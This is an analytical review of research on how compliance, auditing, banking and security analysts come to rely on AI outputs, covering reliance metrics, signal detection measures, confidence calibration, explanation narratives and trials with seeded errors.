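The officers added less when they showed signs of algorithm aversion or were probably tired. The researchers inferred aversion partly from officers' requests for financial data that the AI had already processed, and fatigue from peak hours and working days around holidays. The first measure is similar to rechecking in compliance, but an officer may also request data again because something looks wrong. Still, a second look at the same data is less likely to help than information the system doesn't have, which for a compliance analyst might be how a business unit applies a policy in practice.

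Chen and colleagues also examined accountability. In July 2024 the lender began to evaluate officers explicitly on the quality of the loans they approved, as well as the number. Officers then made better use of information from interviews, and conflicts of interest did less harm, but the harm associated with algorithm aversion and fatigue grew. Because this is a before-and-after comparison at one company, other changes at the same time may explain the results. The results suggest that holding people responsible for mistakes makes them more careful without necessarily making them better at choosing what to check.

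*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment at a large European savings bank in which bankers had the final say over AI-based investment advice. The results did not support the concern that the bankers would override the AI inefficiently.

### Confidence in one's own judgement

Analysts compare the system with themselves, so a mistaken view of their own ability can distort how much they rely on it, even if they judge the system correctly. In a study by He and colleagues, 249 people answered logic questions with AI advice, and those who overestimated their own performance relied on the advice too little. A tutorial that showed participants their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate. Those who had overestimated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately, although the improvement was not statistically significant. Those who had underestimated themselves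 did worse after the tutorial, possibly because they now thought they were better than the AI.

In experiments by Ma and colleagues, people predicted strangers' incomes, first alone and then with an AI suggestion. Helping them match their confidence in individual answers to their accuracy reduced under-reliance and improved their results, but it did not reduce over-reliance. Being correctly unsure gives a person a reason to consider advice, but it does not help them judge whether the advice is wrong.

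Experienced professionals may distrust AI because it threatens their standing. In *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) asked highly experienced auditors to write about either their strongest or their weakest professional skills. The auditors then assessed an aggressive estimate by a client's management, with advice from a human specialist who had relied on AI to a greater or lesser degree. The specialist's qualifications and conclusions were the same in every case. Auditors who had written about their weakest skills, which often included data analytics and IT, gave the advice less weight when it relied heavily on AI, but those who had written about their strongest skills did not. In a second experiment, auditors who wrote about their strongest skills gave advice that relied heavily on AI more weight than auditors in a neutral condition did.

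The auditors who felt less secure were the ones who rejected advice, but this does not contradict the findings on overconfidence, because the two results involve different kinds of confidence. The participants in the logic experiment misjudged how well they could do the task, whereas the auditors were reminded that they lack skills their firms increasingly value. A senior compliance analyst could have both problems, trusting a familiar reading of MiFID II too much while fearing that the system makes that expertise less valuable.

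The exercise that reassured the auditors improved their decisions because the specialist's advice was good. Peecher and his coauthors did not test whether reassured auditors would also accept bad advice more readily. An analyst's confidence may also be justified, particularly in a difficult area where the system is weak. The parallel run can't show whether experience affected reliance, because 12 analysts are too few to usefully compare junior and senior staff.

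### Whether the analysts were right to check less

Guo and colleagues report another pair of figures that seems to show analysts becoming more careful. In the first two weeks, 34% of analysts accepted the system's outputs without independent verification. By the third month, 12% did. The researchers attribute the fall to displayed confidence scores and weekly exercises with seeded errors.

Neither percentage can be a share of 12 analysts. The first falls between four analysts (33%) and five (42%), and the second between one (8%) and two (17%). The percentages may instead be shares of outputs, since Guo and colleagues also call the second figure "uncritical acceptance". But then analysts would have verified 88% of outputs in the third month and rechecked only 23% in the fourth.

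The figures could be compatible if "verification" included quicker checks, such as reading the cited passage. Analysts might then have stopped accepting findings blindly while also doing fewer full rechecks, which would be a good outcome. But Guo and colleagues do not define the measure, so the fall from 34% to 12% is weak evidence that automation bias declined.

The system's improvement explains only part of the drop in rechecking. Between the first and fourth months, the share of flagged gaps that analysts rejected fell by about a third, from 11.8% to 7.6%, while the rechecking rate fell by about 70%. Analysts may also have rejected fewer gaps because they were checking less.

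Some evidence suggests that analysts became better at choosing what to check. They changed or rejected 11.4% of outputs in the first month and 6.1% in the fourth. If they changed or rejected outputs only after a full recheck, they corrected about 15% of the outputs they rechecked in the first month and about 27% in the fourth. This increase would fit their focus on severe findings and findings that crossed frameworks.

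The accuracy of the outputs that analysts did not recheck is unknown. Out of every 1,000 outputs in the fourth month, analysts rechecked about 230 and corrected 61. If 2% of the other 770 were wrong, about 15 errors went uncorrected, while an error rate of 8% would mean about 62, slightly more than the analysts corrected. The published figures are compatible with either rate, so they do not establish whether the system deserved the analysts' trust.

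## How trust calibration is measured

A firm can ask analysts how much they trust the system, test them on cases whose answers it already knows, or read the logs of their ordinary work. Logs are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Tests are more informative, though they take a lot of analysts' time.

### Questionnaires

Most researchers measure trust with questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI do so. The best-known questionnaire is a 12-item scale that Jian and colleagues published in 2000, often called the Trust in Automation Scale, on which people rate statements about a system. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), McGrath and colleagues validated it for current AI applications in 2025 and also produced a three-item version. Scores on both versions changed when researchers made a system more or less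 trustworthy, and scores on the short version predicted how far people intended to rely on the system. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) describes an even shorter scale, on which people report only whether they trust the system and whether they are prepared to rely on it.

Trust scores on these scales are poor predictors of behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they correlated at 0.43 with following the AI's recommendations, accounting for about 18% of the variation. Within each of the three explanation conditions, the correlation was negative, from −0.17 to −0.35, so the overall figure may reflect differences between groups more than differences between people.

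Whether trust predicts reliance also depends on the kind of trust measured. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several kinds, and only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance. The effect of this trust was less than half that of people's prior opinions. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that in earlier studies a person's general propensity to trust did not predict reliance. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they distrusted AI answers because of hallucinations and shallow reasoning, but they still relied on them heavily.

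Confidence can also be misleading. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) asked 400 people to answer logic questions and make estimates before and after seeing a language model's advice. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more when they wrongly followed or ignored the advice than when they made the right choice.

A compliance team is also too small to estimate correlations of this kind precisely. With 12 analysts, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.43 runs from about −0.2 to 0.8. It would be more useful to ask analysts for a prediction that can be checked, such as how many of the next 20 Basel III flags will turn out to be real gaps. If they expect 19 and only 15 are real, they trust the system too much on that kind of text. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) used a similar approach, comparing people's estimates of an AI system's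 performance with its actual performance.

### Deciding before and after seeing the output

Researchers who measure reliance directly mostly use a judge-advisor design, in which a person judges and the system advises. In a compliance test, the analyst would read a duty and the matching policy, record whether there is a gap, look at the system's finding and then record a final decision. An independent expert would have to establish the right answer.

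The initial decision shows what the analyst thought before the system could influence them. If it already matches the system's answer, nobody can tell whether the analyst relied on the system or reached the same conclusion independently, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. Many measures therefore count only the cases in which the analyst's initial decision differed from the system's answer.

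*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, 20 of which used this kind of two-step design. The experiments took three views of what counts as appropriate. Ten took the traditional view and compared the person's final answer with the correctness of the advice. Ten took the appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, and considered only disagreements. The remaining two took the dominance view and assessed whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision.

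| Analyst's initial answer | System's answer | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
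| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

The last row matters in compliance because it covers cases where the analyst and the system both overlook a gap. The traditional view counts these cases as over-reliance, although the analyst might have made the same mistake alone. The appropriateness view excludes them, which makes it better for measuring how analysts respond to the system. However, it does not measure how often both miss the same gap, which is also hard to detect in a parallel run.

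The research has other limitations for a bank. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments, and seven experiments used simulated AI. Raees and Papangelis also note that most of the measures suit tasks with a fixed right answer, which generated text often lacks. The measures are well suited to testing whether analysts accept the label "partial gap", but not whether they notice a weak recommendation in a gap report.

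### The main reliance measures

The simplest measures ignore whether the system was right:

- **Agreement fraction** is the share of all final decisions that match the system's.
- **Switch fraction** is the share of initial disagreements in which the analyst changed to the system's answer.

The logic experiment by He and colleagues described earlier shows why these measures are not enough. Participants' final answers matched the AI's about 67% of the time, which might look like good calibration because the AI was right about as often, but only 57% of their answers were correct because they often agreed with the AI when it was wrong.

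The next measures take correctness into account:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** is the share of disagreements in which the analyst switched, among those where the system was right.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is the share of disagreements in which the analyst did not switch, among those where the analyst was right and the system wrong.
- **Appropriate reliance ratio (ARR)** is RAIR / (1 − RSR), or the switching rate when the system is right divided by the switching rate when it is wrong.

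Bo and colleagues use the ratio to summarize the other two. A value of 1 means the person switches equally often whether the system is right or wrong, so their choices are no better than chance. A value above 1 means they switch more often when the system is right. Bo and colleagues also count cases in which the person and the system gave different wrong answers, and treat switching in those cases as over-reliance. This matters when there are three possible labels, because an analyst might call a duty compliant and the system might call it a partial gap when it is really a full gap.

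Suppose two analysts each judge 100 duties as compliant or not. Each initially disagrees with the system on 30 of them, and the system is right in 20 of those cases. Analyst A switches to the system's answer in 16 of the 20 cases where it is right and 6 of the 10 where it is wrong. Analyst B switches in 12 of the 20 and 1 of the 10. Neither changes an answer that already matched the system's.

| Measure | Analyst A | Analyst B |
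|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 92% | 83% |
| Switch fraction | 73% | 43% |
| RAIR | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| RSR | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| ARR | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| Correct final answers in the 30 disagreements | 20 | 21 |

A and B get almost the same number right for different reasons. A accepts most of the system's good advice but also most of its bad advice, while B rejects nearly all the bad advice but also a lot of the good advice.

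A would have done just as well by accepting everything, since the system was right in 20 of the 30 cases. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) call the success rate of someone who just hands in the AI's output the "AI floor". An analyst's contribution should be measured from that floor, so A's contribution on these disagreements is zero.

Definitions of over-reliance also vary between studies. Raees and Papangelis divide the number of right answers that people changed to wrong ones by the number of all disagreements, which gives A a rate of 20%. Dividing by only the cases where the system was wrong gives 60%. A firm that compares its analysts with published results has to check which definition the researchers used.

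### Separating judgement from willingness to accept

Analysts who behave very differently can have the same ARR. An analyst with a RAIR of 0.06 and an RSR of 0.99 would also score 6.0, despite ignoring almost all of the system's correct advice. Signal detection theory avoids this problem by using two numbers. Sensitivity measures how well the analyst distinguishes right advice from wrong, and bias measures how willing they are to accept advice of either kind.

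If *H* is the switching rate when the system is right and *F* the rate when it is wrong, then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F), and bias = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)],

where *z* converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A negative bias means that the analyst tends to accept, and a positive one that the analyst tends to refuse.

For A, *H* is 0.80 and *F* is 0.60, so sensitivity is 0.84 − 0.25, or about 0.59, and bias is −0.55. For B, sensitivity is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.53, and bias is +0.51. B is much better at recognizing when the system is right, but too reluctant to switch. If B switched more readily with the same sensitivity, the model predicts about 24 correct answers instead of 21. A could get no more than 20 or 21 at any level of caution. B therefore needs to learn to accept more of the system's answers, while A needs to learn to recognize its errors.

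In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied the same theory to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false news. When the AI contradicted their initial answers, people adopted its advice 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.43 and a bias of about +0.63, so the typical participant was less discerning than A and more reluctant than B.

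Thirty disagreements are too few to rank two analysts confidently. The difference in sensitivity between A and B is about 0.95, with a standard error of about 0.8, so it could easily be due to chance. Even 30 may be hard to collect. In the user study by Guo and colleagues, manual and assisted determinations differed in about 7% of updates. If analysts disagreed with the system equally often, each would need to review about 410 updates to produce 30 disagreements, which would take more than 300 hours at the manual speed. A firm would probably have to select cases where it expects disagreement.

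### When missed gaps cost more

The comparison also depends on how serious each kind of error is. Suppose that in all 30 disagreements the system flagged a gap and the analyst initially saw none. An analyst who refuses to switch when the system is right misses a real gap, and one who switches when it is wrong confirms a false alert. A therefore misses four gaps and confirms six false alerts, while B misses eight gaps and confirms one false alert.

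If both kinds of error count equally, B does slightly better, with nine errors against ten. A does better once a missed gap counts more than 1.25 times as much as a false alert. If a missed gap counts ten times as much, A's weighted errors total 46 and B's total 81. Accepting every flag would give a total of only 10, so at this weighting it is better than relying on either analyst's judgement.

The ranking reverses if the system called all 30 duties compliant and the analysts initially saw gaps. An analyst who wrongly switches to the system's answer then drops a real gap. A drops six and B drops one. If a missed gap carries the same tenfold cost, A's errors cost 64 units and B's cost 18. Accepting the system's answer every time would cost 100.

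A firm should measure reliance on flags separately from reliance on "compliant" labels, because a single RAIR or RSR for both would hide the difference between them.

### What ordinary logs can show

Few firms will run judge-advisor tests regularly, because analysts must first do the work manually, before seeing the system's output. Firms can instead use logs of everyday review to measure the override rate, the re-verification rate and review times. If a firm adds seeded errors, it can also measure the share that analysts catch.

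An override rate combines two different things, as this formula shows:

override rate = (share of outputs that are wrong × share of those that analysts override) + (share that are right × share of those that analysts override).

In the parallel run, the override rate fell from 11.4% in the first month to 6.1% in the fourth. The system may have improved, with its error rate falling by the same amount and analysts catching every error in both months. Or 12% of outputs may have been wrong throughout, with analysts catching 95% of the errors in the first month but only 51% in the fourth. Override rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because both produce the same figures.

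The share of flags that analysts did not confirm also fell, from 11.8% to 7.6%, but this is not independent evidence because it comes from the same decisions. Guo and colleagues do not say what the override rate is a share of. It was lower than the share of unconfirmed flags in all four months, which would be impossible if it were a share of flags and every unconfirmed flag counted as an override. It may be a share of all outputs, including duties that the system judged compliant, or analysts may have closed some flags without formally overriding them.

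Re-verification rates are more useful when a firm breaks them down by framework and severity level. The firm could then compare each rate with the error rate that independent experts find in the same category, to see whether analysts check the outputs most likely to be wrong. It would also need to define clearly what counts as a check.

Review time is hard to interpret too, since it also falls when analysts take less care. A firm can learn more by comparing the time analysts spend on right and wrong outputs. If they spend no longer on outputs with seeded errors than on correct ones, they are probably not noticing anything unusual.

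Seeding errors is the only one of these measures for which the firm knows the right answer in advance. The firm needs to measure how often an analyst rejects correct outputs as well as how often they catch errors, because an analyst who rejected everything would catch every error. It can then use both rates to calculate sensitivity and bias, as Peh and colleagues do when they apply signal detection theory to tasks that involve checking AI output. If the successful outcome is catching an error rather than accepting good advice, the sign of the bias reverses, so a negative value indicates a tendency to reject.

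Tests with seeded errors also usually include only a small number of errors. An analyst who catches 16 of 20 has a catch rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 58% to 92%. The seeded errors also have to resemble real ones and be rare enough that analysts don't start to expect them. Guo and colleagues held weekly exercises with seeded errors but do not report how many the analysts caught. That would have been the most useful figure to publish for judging whether analysts could safely check less.

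### Why confirmed precision can't measure trust

Because precision in the parallel run depends on analysts' confirmations, it partly measures the analysts themselves. If *p* is the true precision, then

reported precision = p × (share of real gaps confirmed) + (1 − p) × (share of false alerts confirmed).

Over-reliance raises reported precision because analysts confirm more false alerts, and under-reliance lowers it because they confirm fewer real gaps. In the run, reported precision rose from 88.2% to 92.4%. This could happen even if true precision stayed at 85% every month and analysts confirmed every real gap, provided the share of false alerts they confirmed rose from 21% to 49%.

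A team that confirmed every flag without reading it would produce the best figures. If the 12 analysts had done this for all 1,243 flags, precision would have been 100%, and estimated recall would have risen from 96.0% to 96.4%, because every confirmed false alert would have counted as a gap that the system caught. The analysts would have overridden no flags and finished their reviews very quickly.

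This error can also reinforce itself. The institution gave its analysts weekly figures on the system's accuracy. If those figures came from the analysts' own confirmations, any over-reliance would have made the system look more accurate, which would have encouraged analysts to check even less. To measure true precision, a firm needs a second expert to judge a sample of confirmed flags without seeing the system's report or the analyst's decision.

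### A trial that separates order from verdicts

A system can change analysts' work both by telling them what it has found and by determining what they see first. A cybersecurity experiment shows how to separate these effects. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested an AI agent that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent.

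The trial randomly assigned 167 professional security analysts to three groups, and each analyst classified 25 emails as malicious or not.

- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The blind group (59) saw the emails that the agent considered malicious first, but did not know that an agent had ordered them.
- The aware group (56) saw the emails in the same kind of order, along with the agent's verdicts, short explanations and a statement of how accurate it was.

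Comparing the blind group with the control group isolates the effect of the order, and comparing the aware group with the blind group isolates the effect of the verdicts and explanations. Without the blind group, a firm might credit the explanations with a gain that came from better ordering.

Bono calculates that aware analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, and attributes 83% of the gain to prioritization and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. The calculation assumes the agent makes no errors and analysts skip every email it considers harmless. Much of the 83% therefore comes from skipping emails rather than reading them in a better order. With a less accurate agent and a higher share of malicious emails, the gain falls to 3.1 times.

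The trial also seeded two errors in each queue, one malicious email that the agent labelled harmless and one harmless email that it labelled malicious. The table shows how often analysts gave the same answer as the agent, along with the sensitivity and bias calculated from those rates. The control group never saw the agent's verdicts, so its figures show how often analysts would have given the same answer without them.

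| Agent's verdict | Group | Same answer when agent was right | Same answer when agent was wrong | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Control | 82% | 48% | 0.97 | −0.43 |
| Malicious | Aware | 88% | 54% | 1.07 | −0.64 |
| Harmless | Control | 65% | 17% | 1.34 | +0.28 |
| Harmless | Aware | 86% | 46% | 1.18 | −0.49 |

When the agent wrongly called an email harmless, 46% of aware analysts missed the threat, compared with 17% of the control group. The aware analysts also correctly identified more of the harmless emails. Their sensitivity hardly changed, but their bias moved strongly towards acceptance. The agent's verdict seems to have made them more willing to call an email harmless without making them better at telling harmless emails from threats.

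Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts, since they accepted wrong ones only slightly more often than the control group (54% compared with 48%). But each analyst saw only one such error, so the trial can't rule out a substantial effect (the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −13 to +25 percentage points). Bono also compares these error rates only between the aware and control groups. The order of the emails may therefore explain part of the increase in missed threats, and the blind group's error rates would show how much.

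In compliance, a gap labelled compliant is the equivalent of a malicious email labelled harmless. A bank could use the same three groups, with one working without the system, one receiving updates in the system's order of severity, and one also seeing its findings. With only 12 analysts, four per group, each would need to review about 14 seeded errors of each kind to provide as many observations as the aware group did. Each analyst could also work under all three conditions in turn, with different updates each time, so that differences in skill between groups would not distort the results.

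## What helps analysts rely on the system the right amount

A firm can change how much analysts rely on a system in two ways. It can help them tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, or it can make them more or less willing to accept any output. In signal detection theory, the first raises their sensitivity and the second changes only their bias. The two are easy to confuse if the firm counts only the incorrect findings that analysts reject, because a warning that increases that number may also lead them to reject more correct findings.

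During the parallel run, Guo and colleagues displayed confidence scores, required review of hard cases, published weekly accuracy figures and held exercises with seeded errors. They tested none of these measures against a control group, so most of the evidence on each one comes from other kinds of work.

### Confidence scores and how to check them

A confidence score is meant to show an analyst which outputs need checking. For that, lower scores have to go with more errors, and the number should mean what it appears to mean. The usual test of the second point is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts outputs into bins by score, compares the average score in each bin with the share of outputs that were right, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

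ECE = sum over bins of (outputs in bin / all outputs) × |average score − share right|.

The table shows the calculation for 200 invented outputs.

| Score range | Outputs | Average score | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap | Average score after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 60 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 40 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.63 |

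The ECE is 0.09, so the scores are off by nine percentage points on average. Here they are too high in every bin.

Temperature scaling is a simple repair. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes raw scores called logits. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, *T*. Developers choose *T* using labelled cases that they kept out of training, and pick the value that makes the correct answers most probable. A *T* above 1 makes the scores less extreme, and a *T* below 1 makes them more extreme. For a yes-or-no question, a score *p* becomes

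p′ = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^(1/T)).

With a *T* of 1.6, the average scores change to those in the last column of the table, and the ECE falls to about 0.01. But the outputs stay in the same order, so an analyst who checked the 20 lowest-scoring outputs would check the same 20 as before. Scaling therefore helps analysts decide how much checking is worthwhile, but it doesn't make the scores better at separating right outputs from wrong ones.

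Platt scaling is similar but fits two numbers instead of one, so it can also shift all the scores up or down. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, applied it at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, to a model that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. Afterwards, the ECE was 0.079 overall but 0.021 for scores of 0.8 or more, the range in which the bank raises alerts. Below 0.8, each bin held eight customers or fewer, so the calibration there is largely unknown. A firm can only measure calibration where it has labels, and analysts label few of the cases that a system doesn't flag.

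### Why one average misleads

Confidence scores can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero and still not help an analyst choose which outputs to check. In tests of ComplianceNLP, the cited provisions supported 94.2% of outputs. If the system had given every output a score of 0.942, the scores would have matched overall accuracy exactly, but the analyst could not have used them to tell which outputs were more likely to be unsupported. The scores also would not have matched accuracy for most kinds of duty.

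| Cross-references in the duty | Outputs supported | Error in a constant score of 0.942 | Estimated share of outputs | Estimated share of unsupported outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 2.9 points too low | 49% | 24% |
| One | 93.4% | 0.8 points too high | 32% | 36% |
| Two | 89.8% | 4.4 points too high | 14% | 24% |
| Three or more | 84.6% | 9.6 points too high | 6% | 15% |

The last two columns are estimates because Guo and colleagues don't report how many outputs were in each group. They report that 62% of their test sentences had one cross-reference, 27% had two and 11% had three or more. These shares add up to 100%, so they presumably exclude sentences with none. The estimates apply the same shares here and assume there were enough duties without cross-references to produce the overall 94.2%.

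Accuracy was lower still, at about 79%, for duties with nested conditions spread over several articles, but this figure comes from only 38 cases (95% confidence interval about 64% to 89%). The provisions supported 96.1% of the shortest outputs and 89.4% of the longest. There is some doubt about what the 84.6% measures, because Guo and colleagues also compare it with how often their checking model agreed with experts. It may partly reflect that model's mistakes.

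Temperature scaling can't correct differences like these, because it applies the same rule to every score. A firm would have to calculate the ECE separately for each level of cross-referencing, and perhaps fit a separate *T* for each.

Guo and colleagues report no ECE for the scores their analysts saw. The average score was 0.84, and analysts left about 92% of outputs unchanged. If each score was meant as the probability that an output was correct, either the scores were too low on average or the analysts accepted too many outputs.

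### When a language model states its own confidence

Banks that use a commercial language model often cannot see its internal probabilities, so they may ask the model to state how confident it is. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested such statements in 30 openly available models. On eight classification tasks, each model gave an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared this rating with the model's internal probability for the same answer.

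The two were only weakly related, with an average correlation of 0.135 across individual questions. The ratings also matched accuracy poorly. Their ECE averaged 0.287 in instruction-tuned models and 0.191 in the untuned versions. Ratings often clustered near the top of the scale, where they can't be used to tell answers apart.

Prompts that contained criticism, approval or irrelevant remarks all raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its link to their internal probabilities. Telling the models to base their ratings on those probabilities made no significant difference.

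Stated confidence can still carry some information. In a small test, the researchers collected 16 answers to each question from GPT-4.1-nano and combined them by vote. Accuracy was 73.1% when every answer counted equally and 78.3% when answers with higher stated confidence counted for more. The internal probabilities are also imperfect. Newer models may behave differently, so a bank could check on its own labelled cases whether the ratings vary and whether lower ratings go with more errors.

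### Explanations and written narratives

Explanations are supposed to give analysts something to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. It is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, plausible if people find it coherent, and useful if it helps them do their task. A well-written gap report may be plausible without being faithful or useful.

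The money-mule system at OCBC provides some evidence from everyday financial work. A statistical model scores each customer, and a method called SHAP estimates how much each piece of data contributed to the score. A language model then turns the ten largest contributions into a short narrative of red flags and reasons. Three analysts who used the system for a month said the narratives made alerts less tiring to sort and helped them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible. They also liked that the narratives drew attention to warning signs they did not usually monitor.

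The analysts confirmed 89% of alerts, compared with 61% under the bank's previous rules, and the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. But the scoring model was also new, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the narratives. A persuasive narrative could raise the confirmation rate by making false alerts look real. The analysts rejected about 33 of the month's alerts as false, and Zhang and colleagues at OCBC don't report whether they should have rejected any others.

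Their test of the narratives has a similar weakness. Evaluators rated the factual accuracy of OCBC's chosen language model at 4.2 out of 5 on average, but all 20 alerts in the test involved confirmed mules, so the test can't show how the narratives affect an analyst's judgement when the alert is wrong. All three language models the bank tried sometimes exaggerated the SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten.

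*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such narratives help, using forecasts of a household's weekly electricity consumption and narratives based on SHAP values. The raters in all five experiments were language models rather than people. These models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, had also written the narratives. The table shows how often the raters were right.

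| Task | Without narrative | With narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Same task, with a real or a mismatched narrative | 45.0% | 47.9% real, 45.8% mismatched |
| Predict how the forecast would change with different inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge the error after studying five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Flag forecasts made from corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

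The differences in the first four rows could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, some raters read a narrative about a different week. Their average confidence was 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.95 for raters with the right narrative and 3.81 for those with none. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence whatever it contains, although the increase for the mismatched narratives narrowly missed statistical significance.

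The last result is the most worrying, since raters with a narrative caught only half as many bad forecasts as raters without one. They also accepted slightly more of the good ones, 98.3% compared with 95.0%. These figures give a sensitivity of about 1.1 with or without a narrative, but the bias moves from −1.1 to −1.6. The narratives made raters more willing to accept both good and bad forecasts, much as the AI's "harmless" verdicts affected the security analysts in Bono's trial.

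Lukassen and colleagues describe the narratives as trust heuristics, meaning that readers treat fluent text as a sign of reliability. Since the readers in their experiments were models, this is only a hypothesis about people. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides some supporting evidence from people. In the first of its three studies, 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

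Showing the evidence for each claim might work better than a narrative. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that splits an AI answer into claims and links each one to evidence in scientific papers. It also marks unsupported claims and shows points from the papers that the answer left out. 26 researchers edited AI-written text with this interface and with an ordinary one that only cited sources. They trusted the AI less when they used PaperTrail, but they relied on the AI's text just as much. They found the extra information useful in principle but cluttered, and they had limited time. A list of omitted duties would be valuable in compliance, where omissions are easy to overlook, but busy analysts might not act on it.

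### Deciding before seeing the output

Analysts who record their own decision before they see the system's have to think about the case and can't simply adopt the system's answer. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing. Bo and colleagues cite earlier research in which cognitive forcing worked well, but their own experiment can't show whether deciding first helps, because all 400 participants answered each question before they saw the AI's advice. The puzzle study with 27 people has the same limitation.

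Deciding first may protect people from bad advice, but that study suggests it may also make them defend a bad first answer. Participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, but they were right less than half the time even after seeing its answer. Each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale, reduced their odds of switching by about 42%.

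In a related test by Bo and colleagues, the AI gave its reasoning but left out the conclusion. The equivalent in compliance would be to show an analyst the duty, the policy and the relevant provisions without the label "partial gap". Participants followed wrong advice less often, but on a task that involved estimating quantities they also ignored good advice more often, and they took much longer to answer.

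In compliance, as elsewhere, the main objection to having analysts decide before they see the system's answer is the time it takes. At the manual speed of 47 minutes per update, doing this for every update would cancel most of the time the system saves. Doing it for a random 5% of updates would take each of the 12 analysts about eight hours a month and give the firm independent decisions with which to measure reliance.

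### Forcing review of hard cases

A firm can also decide in advance which outputs are most likely to be wrong, or would do the most harm if they were, and require analysts to check those against the source. If the rule selects the right cases, the team will catch more errors for the same effort, even if individual analysts get no better at spotting them.

Guo and colleagues describe their rule in three ways. One description applies it to all Basel III documents, another to all findings of high or critical severity, and the third only to high or critical findings whose duties contain at least three cross-references. The severity levels in their results also don't include "high".

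The number of cross-references in a duty is a better guide to where errors are than the regulatory framework. The cited provisions did not support 15.4% of outputs for duties with three or more cross-references, more than five times the 2.9% for duties with none. By framework, the share was 7.6% for Basel III and 4.2% for SEC text, a ratio of about 1.8.

A rule limited to duties with three or more cross-references would miss most unsupported outputs, because such duties are rare. By the estimates above, it would cover 6% of all outputs and about 15% of the unsupported ones. Lowering the threshold to two would raise those shares to about 20% and 39%.

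In one published example, the system reported a critical gap in a bank liquidity policy, based on a chain of three documents. The checking model gave one of the report's five sentences a borderline score of 0.71, because the sentence depended on a link between the Basel standard and EU law. The rule required an analyst to review it, and the analyst checked the link by hand and found it correct.

The parallel run couldn't test whether the rule helps, because analysts reviewed every output anyway. The rule also doesn't address gaps the system never reports, such as the known misses in chains of Basel III amendments.

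### Accuracy digests and seeded errors

Guo and colleagues say their weekly digest did more to build trust than any other measure, including training sessions and documentation. The digest compared the system's accuracy with that of the manual process and listed failures as well as successes. They say it worked because analysts could follow the system's record over time instead of judging it by a single demonstration.

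A digest is a reasonable idea because it puts a single missed gap in context. But the only evidence that it worked is that analysts rechecked fewer outputs as the run went on. Over the same period, they gained experience, saw confidence scores and practised on seeded errors, and the builders retrained the system twice. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much each of these contributed.

Weekly figures can also mislead. The 47 known misses average about 2.7 a week. If they occurred at random and the system never changed, about one week in 15 would have no misses and about one in 18 would have six or more. Four months would probably include one of each. Analysts might relax after the week with no misses and lose trust after the week with many, although neither would reflect a change in the system. Cumulative totals would avoid most of this problem.

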